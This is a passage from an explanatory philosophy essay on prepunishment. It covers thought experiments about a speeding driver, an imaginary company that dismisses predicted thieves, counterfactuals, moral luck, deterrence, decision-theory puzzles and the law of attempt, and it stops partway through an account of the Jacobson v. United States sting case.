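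New replied in 1995 that the opportunity matters only if we don't know how Algy will use it. If we do know, then holding back means "waiting for something to happen which we knew was not going to happen". On this account, Ben is acknowledging how Algy will use his ability to choose, not ignoring that ability. Williams adds that if Ben knows Algy will speed, it follows that Algy will speed, but not that he has to.

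Kaiserman supports New with a thought experiment. Suppose Algy has a time machine and could go back and burn his car before he committed any of his past offences, but never will. Nobody would say that the police must therefore ignore those offences in case he undoes them. Kaiserman asks why an unused ability to avoid a future offence should protect Algy from punishment if an unused ability to undo a past one doesn't.

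The reply depends on how reliable Ben's knowledge is. Williams imagines forecasts that are 99% reliable, which he treats as enough to remove reasonable doubt. If Ben jails a hundred drivers on such forecasts, about one of them will keep to the speed limit in the morning. That driver had a real chance to stay innocent and took it, but had already spent a night in prison for an offence that never happened. Courts also convict innocent people of past crimes, but a wrongly convicted defendant can't clear his name by behaving well the next day. This driver could have done so if Ben had waited, although Ben could then no longer have punished the other ninety-nine.

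### Free will and Ben's knowledge

Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Smilansky (2007), in *Determinism and prepunishment*, argues that they have no principled reason to reject prepunishment, which means punishing people before they offend. If determinism is true and the police can predict everything, a compatibilist will still say that Algy will speed freely and deserve the blame. The police know that he won't change his mind, so there is no point in waiting to punish him. Yet accepting prepunishment conflicts with the usual compatibilist claim that determinism makes no difference to ordinary morality, which condemns the practice.

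Beebee (2008), in *Smilansky's Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, replies that the problem comes from predictability and has little to do with determinism. Suppose people have libertarian free will, so that nothing earlier settles what they freely choose, and the police can travel through time. An officer goes forward a week, watches Smith commit a crime, comes back and punishes him. Smith could still change his mind at the last moment, but the officer knows that he won't. Libertarians therefore face the same question about prepunishment as compatibilists. Time travel is far-fetched, as Smilansky could object, but perfect prediction is hardly less so, because it would fail in a chaotic world even if determinism were true. Beebee also doubts that common sense is as firmly against prepunishment as Smilansky thinks, given the laws against conspiracy and preparing for terrorism.

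Beebee seems right about this. Lake strengthens the case by pointing out that not all libertarians think every free act is undetermined. Robert Kane, for instance, holds that a few undetermined choices form a person's character, and that most later acts follow from it. On Kane's view, Algy's speeding could be both free and predictable if it is deep enough in his character.

Real police have no time machine, so Ben would need a more ordinary way to know that Algy will speed tomorrow. Kaiserman supposes that Algy has broken the speed limit on the same stretch of road every day for twenty years and regards this as part of who he is. On a popular theory, a person knows something if their belief is true and could not easily have been false. Ben's belief that Algy will speed would meet this standard. Ben has no fingerprints or photographs from tomorrow, but we all claim to know some things about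 the future without such evidence, for example that a friend will look at her phone today.

Ben's power to detain Algy is a bigger problem. If he can hold Algy overnight, he can presumably hold him until 10:32, and while he is seriously considering that, he doesn't know that Algy will speed at 10:31. Kaiserman answers by changing the case slightly, so that Algy will speed at his first opportunity, whenever that is, and only a life sentence or constant surveillance would stop him. Both would be absurdly harsh for speeding, so Ben rules them out and therefore knows that Algy will speed. This works, but the forecast is now partly about Ben, because Algy will speed both because he wants to and because Ben has decided not to stop him.

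### Verdicts that the crime did not cause

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the White Queen, who remembers the future, tells Alice about the King's Messenger. He is already in prison, although his trial doesn't begin until next Wednesday and his crime comes after that. In *Future law*, Sorensen (2006) asks whether the unpredictability of crime is the only thing wrong with punishing the Messenger. Sorensen argues that a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by helping to cause it. Because causes come before their effects, a verdict given before the crime is never justified, however certain the judge is.

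The theory concerns causes more than dates, as a time-travel story in Philosophical Disquisitions illustrates. Bruno commits a murder, hears the verdict and escapes into the past, where the police catch and punish him. His punishment comes years before his crime by the calendar, but it still seems fair because the crime led to the verdict.

Sorensen's theory also explains a puzzle about evidence. Suppose either Alan or Beatrice committed a murder, and men committed 95% of past murders. A court should not convict Alan on that figure, yet it could convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time. Sorensen's explanation is that if Alan committed the murder, it caused the eyewitness's testimony but not the statistic.

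Kaiserman responds with the example of a witness who says that, the day before a killing, the accused told her she was going to commit it. The killing didn't cause that conversation, but a court may rely on the conversation as evidence because the same intention led to both. Algy's announcement to Ben is evidence of the same kind.

Sorensen might say that the killing still caused the verdict, because without a body there would have been no trial. But if that is enough, a verdict against Alan based on the statistic also passes the test, provided that he did it, and the theory no longer explains why the statistic isn't good enough. If the crime must instead cause the evidence that points to the culprit, the theory wrongly excludes the witness's testimony. Kaiserman's argument is stronger. The cases still differ, because the court that hears the witness already knows that somebody has died,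 whereas nobody has broken the speed limit when Ben locks Algy up.

### When the punishment causes the crime: Jim and Rosie

Algy's night in prison has no effect on his driving. Sorensen also imagined a Judge Farsighted, who jails a woman for a future attack on him, which she carries out from resentment when she gets out. In Kaiserman's version, Jim jails Rosie for a future assault. She is so angry at the injustice that she assaults Jim as soon as he releases her, and he rules that she can go free because she has already served her sentence. This seems absurd to many people. Kaiserman agrees, but thinks the absurdity depends on how Jim knows about the assault.

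Suppose first that Rosie will attack Jim if he jails her and won't if he doesn't, and that Jim knows this. He may punish her only if he knows that she will commit the assault, and he can know that only if he already knows that he will jail her. But he is still deciding, and people can't seriously deliberate about a choice while already knowing what they will choose. Jim's reasoning is therefore incoherent, though the events themselves could happen. He could jail her in a fit of temper, she could hit him on her release, and anyone who had forecast the assault would have been right. But he can't use the assault as his reason for jailing her, because until he decides to jail her, he can't know that it will happen. He also has an ordinary reason not to jail her, because then she will hurt nobody.

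In Kaiserman's next version, an oracle tells Jim that Rosie will assault him, but not why. Jim believes it and jails her, and it later turns out that the jailing caused the assault. Kaiserman calls this tragic but not incoherent. Jim's reasoning is coherent only because he misunderstands the forecast. The oracle gave him an outcome forecast, which already allowed for the jailing, but he also treats it as a baseline forecast. If he suspected that the jailing might be the cause, he would be back in the incoherent version, unable to assume the assault would happen until he knew whether he would jail her.

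Stephen Kearns argued in 2008 that such a punishment can't be justified, because it sets off the events that lead to the offence. Kaiserman replies with another time-travel case, in which Jim jails Rosie for an assault yesterday that she doesn't remember, and she is so furious that she later travels back and commits it. Kaiserman regards this as a normal punishment for a past crime, even though it also led to the offence. He may be right, but in this case the assault had already happened when Jim decided to punish it. In the oracle case, Jim could still have prevented the assault by doing nothing. He may not be to blame for the mistake, but that doesn't make the punishment right.

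Finally, suppose that Rosie has hated Jim for years and will assault him whether he jails her or not. If he does jail her, that gives her a new motive, which she acts on before the old one takes effect. This is coherent, because Jim can know that the assault is coming without knowing what he will decide. The forecast isn't self-fulfilling, because the jailing causes the assault but doesn't make it any more likely, since it was certain anyway. Kearns doubted that even a perfect predictor would have to know what Rosie would do in both cases. Kaiserman replies that we know such things all the time, for example that the sun will rise whether or not we eat a banana. But jailing Rosie, unlike eating a banana, could plausibly affect the outcome, so Jim would need unusually good evidence that her anger at prison made no difference.

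### Whether this is just provocation

Kearns also suggested that punishing someone in a way that causes the crime is really provocation. Kaiserman illustrates this objection with Ant, who locks Dec in his dressing room for a day, knowing that Dec will punch him for it. Dec's punch doesn't justify locking him in, and the objection is that Jim is in no better position than Ant.

Kaiserman has three answers. Calling something provocation already implies that it is wrong, so the charge assumes what it has to prove. Punishment also communicates condemnation, which Ant's prank does not. And we accept punishments that lead to other crimes. Suppose jailing Eric for theft deters ten other people from stealing but drives Ernie, who depended on Eric's income, to steal. It still seems permissible to jail Eric.

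None of this justifies Jim in jailing Rosie if she would not otherwise attack him. The objector can drop the word "provocation" and still ask what entitles Jim to lock her up. Jim can't appeal to the message of condemnation, because he would be condemning Rosie for an assault that she will commit only because he condemns her. Eric is a thief whether or not anyone jails him, but Rosie commits no assault if Jim leaves her alone. Kaiserman's answer is more plausible when Rosie would have attacked Jim anyway, because then her offence doesn't depend on the punishment. But then she is in much the same position as Algy, who would have sped without his night in prison.

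### If the future is open

In the case so far, it is already true the evening before that Algy will speed. Some philosophers think the future is open, so nothing makes it true or false that he will speed until he does or doesn't. This goes further than saying that his choice is undetermined. Kaiserman points out that even if determinism were false and several futures were possible, there could still be a fact about which one would happen.

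If the future is open in the stronger sense, nobody is yet a future wrongdoer, not even a man who has sped every day for twenty years. Ben can truthfully say that Algy intends to speed and very probably will, since those are facts about the present, but he can't truthfully say that Algy will speed. Kaiserman concludes that the question of prepunishing Algy doesn't arise, because there is no future speeding to punish him for. This is a problem for New, who needed it to be possible for someone to know that the offence was coming.

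Williams notes that people pay for services in advance, so a payment can be for something that doesn't exist yet. If the future is open, Ben could similarly hold Algy's cheque as a deposit. He could cash it at 10:32 if the radar showed that Algy had sped and otherwise send it back, but he couldn't do the same with a night in prison.

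## Dismissed for a theft that never happens: the MegaTech employee

Algy speeds whether or not Ben jails him, but Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021) describes a case in which the punishment prevents the offence. MegaTech, an imaginary company, has laid off its payroll staff, so its employees take their own salaries from the vault every Friday. To stop them from taking more than they are owed, the company forecasts on Monday who would steal on Friday and dismisses those people at once. The forecasts are reliable enough to prove beyond reasonable doubt that someone would steal.

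Greene casts the reader as the employee, here called Marta. When her boss dismisses her, she protests that she wasn't planning to steal, and that even if she wanted the money, it wouldn't be worth the risk of punishment. Her boss replies that if she had kept her job, she would have been alone in the vault on Friday and realized that nobody would notice if she took extra. She would also have remembered that MegaTech dismisses people only on Mondays, concluded that the danger had passed, and taken the money.

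The prediction that Marta would steal if MegaTech kept her on is a baseline forecast. The outcome forecast is that she won't steal, because she no longer has access to the vault. Both can be correct, and if they are, she is a counterfactual wrongdoer.

Greene says that Dick's precogs are not "seeing the future", because what they see never occurs. MegaTech's predictors don't see the future either, since Marta will not be in the vault on Friday. They work out how she would behave in a situation that the company then prevents. Greene therefore thinks "counterfactual murder" is a better name than "future murder" for what Precrime punishes, and Marta's offence is a counterfactual theft. Kaiserman would not call her dismissal punishment, since there is no theft to punish. Milevski agrees that prevention which always succeeds isn't punishment, but thinks we still need to examine its morality. That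 seems right, because Marta has lost her job whatever we call it.

MegaTech's records can't confirm the forecast, just as a year in a cell couldn't confirm Ruben's, so Greene stipulates that the forecasts are reliable. To test such forecasts, a real company would have to keep on some of the predicted thieves and count how many of them stole.

### Whether she would have stolen

Most philosophers evaluate claims about what would have happened with an account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed. As Hájek summarises it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, a claim that something would have happened under some condition is true exactly when that thing happens in the possible worlds that meet the condition and otherwise most resemble ours. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. To test the claim about Marta, we check whether she steals in the worlds most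 like ours in which MegaTech keeps her on.

The account gives a clear answer only if Marta does the same thing in all of those worlds. Hartman, in *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, explains why she may not. If nothing settles a free choice until the person makes it, then among the worlds with the same laws and the same history up to that moment, she steals in some and doesn't in others, and these worlds are equally close to ours. On Lewis's version of the account, it is then false that she would have stolen and also false that she would have taken only her salary.

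Theologians argued about this problem long before Stalnaker and Lewis. *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (Adams 1977) starts from a Bible story. David is in the town of Keilah when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the townspeople will hand David over. God answers yes to both questions, so David leaves, and neither thing happens. Jesuit theologians in the sixteenth century took the story as proof of "middle knowledge", God's knowledge of what every possible free creature would do in every situation. Adams (1991) distinguishes this from foreknowledge, which concerns what will happen. Middle knowledge corresponds to a baseline forecast, and foreknowledge to an outcome forecast.

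Adams doubts that there was any fact for God to know about what Saul would have done. A siege can't make "Saul would have besieged Keilah" true, because there never was one. If Saul's circumstances guaranteed that he would attack, he would not have attacked freely in Adams's sense, which requires that nothing determines the choice. Saul's intentions and character support only the claim that he would probably have attacked, because people change their minds and act out of character. Adams points out that this probability was enough for a prudent man to act on. Similarly, MegaTech can have good reason to keep Marta away from the vault without knowing that she would definitely have stolen.

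Adams also denies that the closest-world account solves the problem, because somebody still has to decide which similarities count. If overall resemblance is the standard, the closest world in which David stays may be one where Saul never comes, since history then continues much as it really did. By the same standard, the closest world in which Marta keeps her job is one where she takes only her salary, because no theft took place in the real world either, but that is obviously a bad reason to call her honest. Similarity of character seems more relevant, but if it were always decisive, nobody could have acted out of character in a situation that didn't arise.

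Compatibilists can avoid this argument by saying that Marta's character and circumstances would have caused her to steal, and that she would still have done it freely. Others accept that free choices are undetermined but believe there are facts about what people would have done that don't depend on any other facts. The Jesuit Francisco Suárez held a view like this, and Adams replied that he had no idea what such a fact would be. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends a modern version, and Hájek argues against it in *Contra counterfactism*. Stefánsson accepts that nobody can observe such facts, so even if they exist, MegaTech could only estimate how likely it was that Marta would have stolen.

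In *Most Counterfactuals are False*, Hájek goes further than Adams. He argues that a claim about what would have happened, whether about a person or a coin, is false if there was any chance, however small, of a different result. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness". He uses a heavily biased coin and 100 million tosses to answer the objection that a very high chance should be good enough, but the argument also works with employees.

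Suppose MegaTech dismisses 500 people, each of whom would have had a 99% chance of stealing, independently of the others. If a 99% chance of something is enough to say that it would have happened, then each of them would have stolen if the company had kept them all on, so all 500 would have stolen. But the chance of all 500 stealing is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one would have stayed honest is over 99%, so by the same rule, they would not all have stolen. The rule therefore leads to a contradiction, and raising the threshold, short of 100%, only increases the number of employees needed to produce one.

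Hájek concludes that the claim "she would have stolen" is false of each employee, although "she would very probably have stolen" can be true. About five of the 500 would have stayed honest, but there is no fact about which five.

In *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, Boylan replies that this reasoning would also rule out much of our knowledge of the future. Suppose you see a plate slip out of someone's hands but don't see which hand dropped it. You know that it will smash, so you seem to know that if the left hand dropped it, it will smash. Physics leaves a minute chance that it won't. If a minute chance makes "would" claims false, it should make this claim false too. Then you wouldn't know the claim, and so you wouldn't know that the plate will smash. Boylan's argument suggests that anyone who uses tiny chances to deny that MegaTech can know what Marta would have done must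 also deny that Ben can know Algy will speed. The argument doesn't help MegaTech if there was a substantial chance that Marta would have stayed honest.

### What stays the same if she keeps her job

Even people who accept claims about what would have happened must decide what else to change when they imagine Marta keeping her job. In Greene's story, she knows on Friday how the forecasting scheme works. Without that knowledge, she might not steal.

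| What we imagine | What Marta expects if she steals | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| MegaTech keeps her on, and she knows that it punishes only on Mondays, before the theft | No punishment | Steals |
| MegaTech keeps her on, but she believes that it also punishes thieves afterwards | A risk of punishment | Takes her salary |
| MegaTech has no predictors and punishes the thieves it catches | A risk of punishment | Takes her salary |
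| MegaTech has no predictors and never punishes theft | No punishment | Steals |

A baseline forecast assumes that the predictor takes no action, which could mean either that MegaTech doesn't dismiss Marta this Monday or that it has no forecasting scheme at all. She steals in the first case but is honest in the second, as long as the company punishes thieves in the usual way. So her protest on Monday was reasonable. She was describing how she behaves when theft is risky, while her boss was describing how she would behave once the company had removed the risk.

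The forecast is correct that Marta would steal if MegaTech didn't dismiss her. But MegaTech can't claim on that basis that its scheme prevented a theft, because without the scheme she might have taken only her salary.

The predictors are reliable, so if Marta had kept her job, the most likely explanation would be that she was honest and they had noticed. On that reading, "if she had kept her job, she would have stolen" is false. Her boss instead means that Marta, exactly as she is, would have stolen if nobody had sent the dismissal letter. The boss's reading is the right one for someone deciding whether to send the letter, because holding it back would not make her more honest.

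### Whether she is to blame

If it is true that Marta would have stolen, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's work on moral luck implies that she is as blameworthy as a thief. Moral luck occurs when factors outside people's control affect how much praise or blame they deserve, and Zimmerman thinks there is hardly any. *Moral Luck Defended* (Hanna 2012) sets out his argument with two assassins. George shoots his target dead. Georg, who is just like him, can't fire because a truck blocks his view. Zimmerman argues that they are equally blameworthy, because only the truck makes the difference and neither man controlled it. He adds that both are as blameworthy as a murderer, because Georg would freely have killed his target.

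The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Zimmerman separates how many things people are responsible for from how responsible they are. George and Georg are equally responsible, though only George is responsible for a death. Zimmerman extends this to people who never planned or attempted anything. In his view, such a person is responsible for nothing in particular but is as blameworthy as someone who did wrong, because of what she would have done. Marta's dismissal has the same role as the truck.

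Norvin Richards, who holds a similar view, suggests that we hesitate to blame people in this way only because we rarely know what they would have done. MegaTech's forecasts would remove that reason, but many people would presumably still hesitate.

Hanna thinks they would be right to. Georg seems as bad as George largely because he was trying to kill someone and luck stopped him, whereas Marta wasn't trying to do anything. Hanna also describes Jimmy, who has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. Jimmy knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past then. If people are as blameworthy as their worst counterfactual choices would make them, Jimmy is as blameworthy as someone who broke the promise. Zimmerman could limit the principle to situations that people can't control, but then Jimmy would become as blameworthy as a promise-breaker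 on the day the restaurant closed down. An employee who asks a colleague to come to the vault with her because she doesn't trust herself is in Jimmy's position, and it would be perverse to blame her as a thief.

The principle also spreads blame very widely. Marta's boss, for example, would presumably have stolen in some situations, and so would be blameworthy too. In Hanna's example, Jenny has grown up in a peaceful, isolated utopia and never developed the strength to resist tyranny. She would collaborate if she lived somewhere like Nazi Germany, but it is hard to believe that she is as bad as a real collaborator. Zimmerman accepts that his view "opens up the floodgates", and Hartman argues that it could make everyone infinitely blameworthy, since each of us would do wrong in endlessly many situations.

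Hartman also argues from what blame is for. Charles has never gambled recklessly and thinks it would be wrong to bet his family's savings, but his wife somehow knows that he would do it if he lost his job. If she resents him for this now, she has nothing in his actual conduct or beliefs to object to. Marta is a less sympathetic case, because she protested that theft wasn't worth the risk and never said that it was wrong. Her boss can fairly criticise that attitude, but it is much less serious than stealing.

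Zimmerman replies to those who doubt that claims like "Georg would have killed" are ever true. He argues that if there was a 99% chance that Georg would have killed, then either Georg is 99% as responsible as George or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Hanna imagines that the truck moves and Georg decides not to shoot. It is still true that he was 99% likely to shoot, but nobody would call him 99% as responsible as a murderer. The same would be true of an employee whom MegaTech kept on by mistake and who stole nothing.

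Philip Swenson suggested in 2022 that luck in our circumstances may be fair even if it affects what we deserve. His example of a rescue can be adapted to theft. Suppose Marta has a 90% chance of stealing. Because resisting would be hard for her, she would deserve 90 units of praise for resisting and only 10 units of blame for stealing. Her expected score is 0.1 × 90 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is also the score of someone who never enters the vault. If MegaTech dismisses her, she deserves neither praise nor blame, and luck has given her no unfair advantage over a colleague who went in and stole. This argument requires the numbers to balance exactly, and it isn't clear why they always would.

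### Why the threat fails on Friday

MegaTech might answer that its policy is meant to discourage theft, whoever is to blame. Most philosophers in this debate assumed that prepunishment would at least do that. New wrote that it could deter offenders just as punishment afterwards does, and Smilansky granted that it might be useful. On their view, prepunishment was a problem for people who care about desert, but little problem for consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results.

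Greene argues that they have a serious problem. Even if Marta, in the vault on Friday, would give up the theft at any risk of its causing her punishment, she faces no such risk, because nothing she does on Friday can change what happened on Monday. A company that caught only one thief in fifty afterwards would deter her more.

The same is true if the punishment doesn't prevent the theft. If MegaTech gave predicted thieves half a dozen lashes on Monday and kept them on, Marta would know on Friday whether she had been lashed, and stealing would not add to her punishment either way. Punishing only those who already intend to steal doesn't help either. Greene compares this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone wins a large sum if she intends tonight to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow. She has a good reason to form the intention, but none to drink the toxin the next day. Marta would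 likewise have a reason on Monday not to intend to steal, but no reason on Friday not to steal.

Greene divides people into the willingly compliant, who would obey the rule without the threat of punishment, the grudgingly compliant, who obey only because of the threat, and the noncompliant, who disobey anyway. Suppose MegaTech has 600 employees of the first kind, 350 of the second and 50 of the third. Under ordinary punishment, 50 people steal. If perfect forecasts replace ordinary punishment, the 350 grudging employees would no longer be punished for stealing on Friday, so they would steal if the company kept them on. MegaTech therefore dismisses 400 people. It can truthfully say that all 400 would have stolen under its current rules, but 350 of them would not have stolen under the old ones.

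Greene expects the same change to fill the prisons if it were made across a whole society. Even people who care only about results may not want a system that locks up everyone who would offend if they could get away with it, though Milevski called prepunishment that never fails "a perfect system of crime prevention". Greene accepts that preventing harm could sometimes justify imprisoning so many people, which is more plausible for murder than for theft. MegaTech would dismiss 400 people to avoid 50 thefts.

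The threat can still work if MegaTech announces the policy before it makes its forecasts. Employees with a grudge can then resign, try to become people who wouldn't steal even when it was safe, or limit their own opportunities, for example by arranging never to be alone in the vault. According to Greene, if prepunishment deters at all, it does so by giving people a reason to change what they want or what they will be able to do. Punishment after the crime can deter without either change, because it makes the crime itself risky.

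### Punishing both before and after

Most real systems would keep some punishment after the offence. Greene works out what happens when a company catches some would-be thieves beforehand and some of the rest afterwards. For someone who is willing to steal, the overall chance of punishment is:

chance of being caught before + (chance of being missed before × chance of being caught after)

With 50% for each, this is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. The table gives Greene's three cases and adds an employee who would steal only if the risk on Friday were below 30%.

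| Caught before | Caught after, if missed before | Overall chance of punishment for a willing thief | Risk on Friday | The employee with a 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% | Stays honest |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% | Would steal, so faces an 82% chance of punishment |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% | Stays honest |

The last two systems punish the same share of willing thieves, but one leaves more people willing to steal. When the risk on Friday is 80%, only people who would accept a risk that high are willing. When it is 10%, many more are, and most of them lose their jobs before they reach the vault. The employee with the 30% limit would never accept an 82% chance of punishment, but by Friday only the 10% matters to her. Greene concludes that a society that uses prepunishment should keep punishment after the crime much more reliable. Otherwise, better forecasts can make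 things worse for people whom an ordinary threat would have kept honest.

Greene's other remedy is to punish people in advance only once they have taken a "substantial step" towards the crime, as the law of attempt already requires in many places. John would murder his ex-wife Joan if he had a gun and could get away with it. If the authorities make their forecast before he decides whether to buy a gun, the threat of prison can't deter him from buying one, because the forecast is already fixed. If they wait until he has bought one, he can avoid prison by not buying it, and without a gun he won't kill Joan.

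The remedy works only if the crime requires a step that innocent people can easily avoid. At MegaTech everybody has to enter the vault to collect their pay, so entering it can't be that step. The company would have to choose another, such as bringing a second bag, but a thief with large pockets could steal without one.

### Letters would deter as well

Kaiserman considers a more limited policy in which the authorities still punish offenders after the crime, and punish in advance only those, such as Algy, who will certainly offend and couldn't be punished later. One objection is that someone who has already served her sentence might as well commit the crime. Kaiserman replies that punishment never deters the crime it punishes, even when it comes afterwards, and that its purpose is to deter other crimes.

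He then asks how the policy affects someone who is thinking about murder. Kaiserman divides murderers into four groups, according to when the authorities could convict them. Suppose that she estimates her own chances of belonging to each group, if she kills, as follows:

- Before or after the murder: 20%
- Only before: 20%
- Only after: 20%
- Never: 40%

If the authorities punish only afterwards, she expects a 20% + 20% = 40% chance of punishment. If they also punish the "only before" group in advance, the chance rises to 60%. If she is about to pull the trigger and nobody has punished her, she can rule out the "only before" group, which leaves 80% of the original possibilities. Punishment follows in half of these, so her estimate falls to 40/80 = 50%, which is still higher than the 40% she would expect without prepunishment.

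So the policy would deter her even at the last moment. But Kaiserman points out that this gain comes entirely from what she has learned. The authorities could instead write to everyone in the "only before" group, telling them that they will commit a crime nobody will be able to punish them for. Anyone who had not received a letter could then do the same calculation and get 50%, and nobody would have to go to prison in advance. The letters would reassure the people who got them, but Kaiserman's authorities already know that those people will offend. This prediction has to remain true after the letters are sent, but some recipients might be shocked into changing their minds.

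Letters can't replace the 60%, which is what people expect before they know which group they are in. That expectation gives them a stronger reason to avoid bad company and let go of grudges, and parents and teachers a stronger reason to step in early. Kaiserman defends prepunishment on these grounds. His conclusion is more favorable to prepunishment than Greene's, but they largely agree about how it works, since both expect it to influence people well before the crime. Kaiserman's calculation also gives Greene's result for MegaTech. If nobody is ever punished afterwards, the groups that face later punishment are empty, and the estimate on Friday falls to zero.

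### Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker

Greene links these cases to two puzzles in decision theory, the study of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you two boxes. The first holds a thousand dollars. The second holds a million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. In the "transparent" version, you can see what is inside before you choose. Taking both boxes always gets you a thousand dollars more than taking only the second, but people who would take both for that reason usually find the second box empty. Non-preventive prepunishment has the same structure. On Friday, Marta knows whether she has been lashed, and stealing makes her richer either way, but people who would steal for that reason usually get lashed.

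MegaTech's actual policy is closer to one of Derek Parfit's cases. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her when they arrive. Once he is in town, he gains nothing by paying. If she can tell that he is the kind of person who would then refuse, she leaves him in the desert. Marta's job corresponds to the lift, and taking only her salary corresponds to paying the driver.

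Marta should steal according to both of the best-known theories of rational choice. In causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the best expected effects. In evidential decision theory, it is the one that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The theories give different answers in the original Newcomb's problem, where you can't see into the big box, because taking both boxes is bad news about what the big box contains. But Marta already knows that she has kept her job, so stealing can't be bad news about whether she kept it.

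Evidential and causal decision theory would again lead to different choices if MegaTech made its forecasts on Monday but kept them secret until after Friday. If Marta followed evidential decision theory, she might not steal, because stealing would suggest that a dismissal letter was already waiting for her. If she followed causal decision theory, she would steal anyway, since her choice could not affect whether the letter was there. The company would deter some people this way, but only by letting its predicted thieves into the vault.

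Some other theories, including Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, recommend taking one box even when both are transparent, and paying the driver. On functional decision theory, people should choose as if their choice also settled what a good predictor of their reasoning would have concluded. Greene acknowledges that, on theories like this, the threat should deter rational people. Marta would take only her salary, the predictors would foresee it, and she would keep her job. But MegaTech forecasts what its employees would actually do, so a grudging employee who would think on Friday that the danger had passed will lose her job on Monday, whichever theory is correct.

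## What a person would have done without the police: attempted murder and the Jacobson sting

MegaTech is imaginary, but when the police interrupt a crime or undercover officers suggest one, real courts also have to judge what people would have done if the authorities had acted differently.

Greene illustrates the interrupted crime with another version of John, who already has a gun. His friends tell the police that he plans to murder his ex-wife, Joan, soon. Detectives follow him and arrest him for attempted murder as he nears her house with the gun in his hand. Greene compares this with a Precrime version in which precogs report the same plot and officers arrest John at his apartment for "future murder". Both arrests rest on the same baseline forecast, that John will kill Joan unless somebody stops him. Greene argues that the quality of the evidence matters morally, but its source does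 not.

The detectives' version also differs in that John has set out. Whether this matters in itself, or only as better evidence of what was going to happen, depends on what exactly he is guilty of.

### What John is guilty of

Many American states base their law of attempt on the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, attempted murder requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards the killing, such as lying in wait for the victim or breaking into the place where the killer plans to attack. Someone who has gone this far still has a defence if he gave up the crime in a way that showed "a complete and voluntary renunciation of his criminal purpose". John would have this defence if he thought better of it and drove home, but not if he turned back because he saw a patrol car.

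Greene sets out two readings of these rules. On the counterfactual reading, John's crime is that he would have murdered Joan, or at least attacked her, if the detectives had not stopped him. The evidence for this is that he intended to kill her and drove to her house armed. On the actual reading, his crime is that he set out with a gun, intending to kill her, and it doesn't matter what he would have done at the door.

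The renunciation defence is the best argument for the counterfactual reading. If the intention and the step were the whole crime, John would already have committed it when he turned back, and it would be odd to acquit him. The acquittal makes sense if they are only evidence of what he was going to do, because turning back defeats that evidence. Greene adds that the Code usually treats an attempt as seriously as the completed offence, and that prosecutors never charge both, although in most places they can charge a conspiracy as well as the crime it led to. Some courts also use a "probable desistance" test, asking whether the defendant had gone so far that he would probably have finished the crime if nobody had interrupted him.

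According to Greene, the philosopher Gideon Yaffe also defines attempts by what the person would have done, but would let renunciation reduce the sentence without excusing the crime. For Yaffe, an attempt is complete if the person would commit the crime if he had the means and the opportunity and did not change his mind. Because of that last condition, the claim describes how firmly John had decided more than it predicts what he would have done.

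The actual reading fits better with the law's line between preparing for a crime and attempting it. Katz (1999), in *Preempting Oneself*, explains that on one common view a person who has not crossed this line is still "within his rights", however likely he is to cross it. Katz borrows Robert Nozick's argument that a country may defend itself against a neighbour that has started the countdown on a weapon with a 2.5% chance of working, but may not attack one that is merely growing stronger, even if the chance of war is the same. So the difference between the two cases can't be one of probability. If John's step were only evidence, a good enough forecast could replace it, and a court could convict him at his apartment.

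People who accept the actual reading can explain renunciation by saying that John did wrong when he set out, but that punishing him no longer serves a purpose once he has changed his mind. They can also use two arguments from the philosopher Bill Wringe, both of which Greene tries to answer. Wringe argues that if the law punished people for crimes they were going to commit, it would never punish bungled attempts. Greene replies that the bungler would have succeeded but for circumstances he didn't foresee. This reply works for a pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket. Its implications are less clear for someone who tries to kill with a voodoo doll, because he also didn't foresee that the doll would be useless.

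Wringe also holds that punishment should make offenders feel remorse, and that nobody can feel remorse for something they haven't done. Greene answers that a man who learned that he would have murdered his wife if the police had not come ought to feel something very like remorse. That seems right about John, but he can also regret the plan and the journey he actually made.

The two readings lead to different verdicts only in unusual cases. Suppose John would certainly have lost his nerve on the doorstep. He is guilty on the actual reading and innocent on the counterfactual one, but no court could know that he would have lost his nerve. Greene concludes that some real convictions are best understood as punishment for what the person would have done, and that prepunishment therefore already exists. This is plausible where courts use the probable desistance test. But these courts still require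 an intention and some conduct, so they do not convict anyone on a forecast alone. They would not convict Marta, who had planned nothing when MegaTech dismissed her.

### Twenty-six months of letters

John had his plan before the police heard of him. In a sting, officers propose the crime themselves, so their prediction that someone will offend can help make him do it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. United States* (1992).

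In February 1984 Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old farmer in Nebraska, ordered two magazines from a Californian bookshop. They contained photographs of nude boys but showed no sexual activity, and receiving them was legal. He testified that he had expected pictures of men aged 18 or over. That May a new federal law made it a crime to receive sexually explicit images of children by post. The same month, postal inspectors found his name on the shop's mailing list.

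The inspectors inferred from the list that he might be willing to break the new law, and set out to see whether he was. Over the next few years two government agencies wrote to him as five invented organisations and an invented pen friend. The "American Hedonist Society" sent him a questionnaire in January 1985. He indicated that he enjoyed sexual material about preteens but opposed paedophilia. In 1986 a supposed lobbying group told him that it campaigned against laws restricting sexual freedom, and he replied that freedom of the press was under attack. The pen friend, a postal inspector, used "mirroring", claiming to share whatever interests the target expressed. Jacobson wrote him two letters, which did not mention children, and then stopped.

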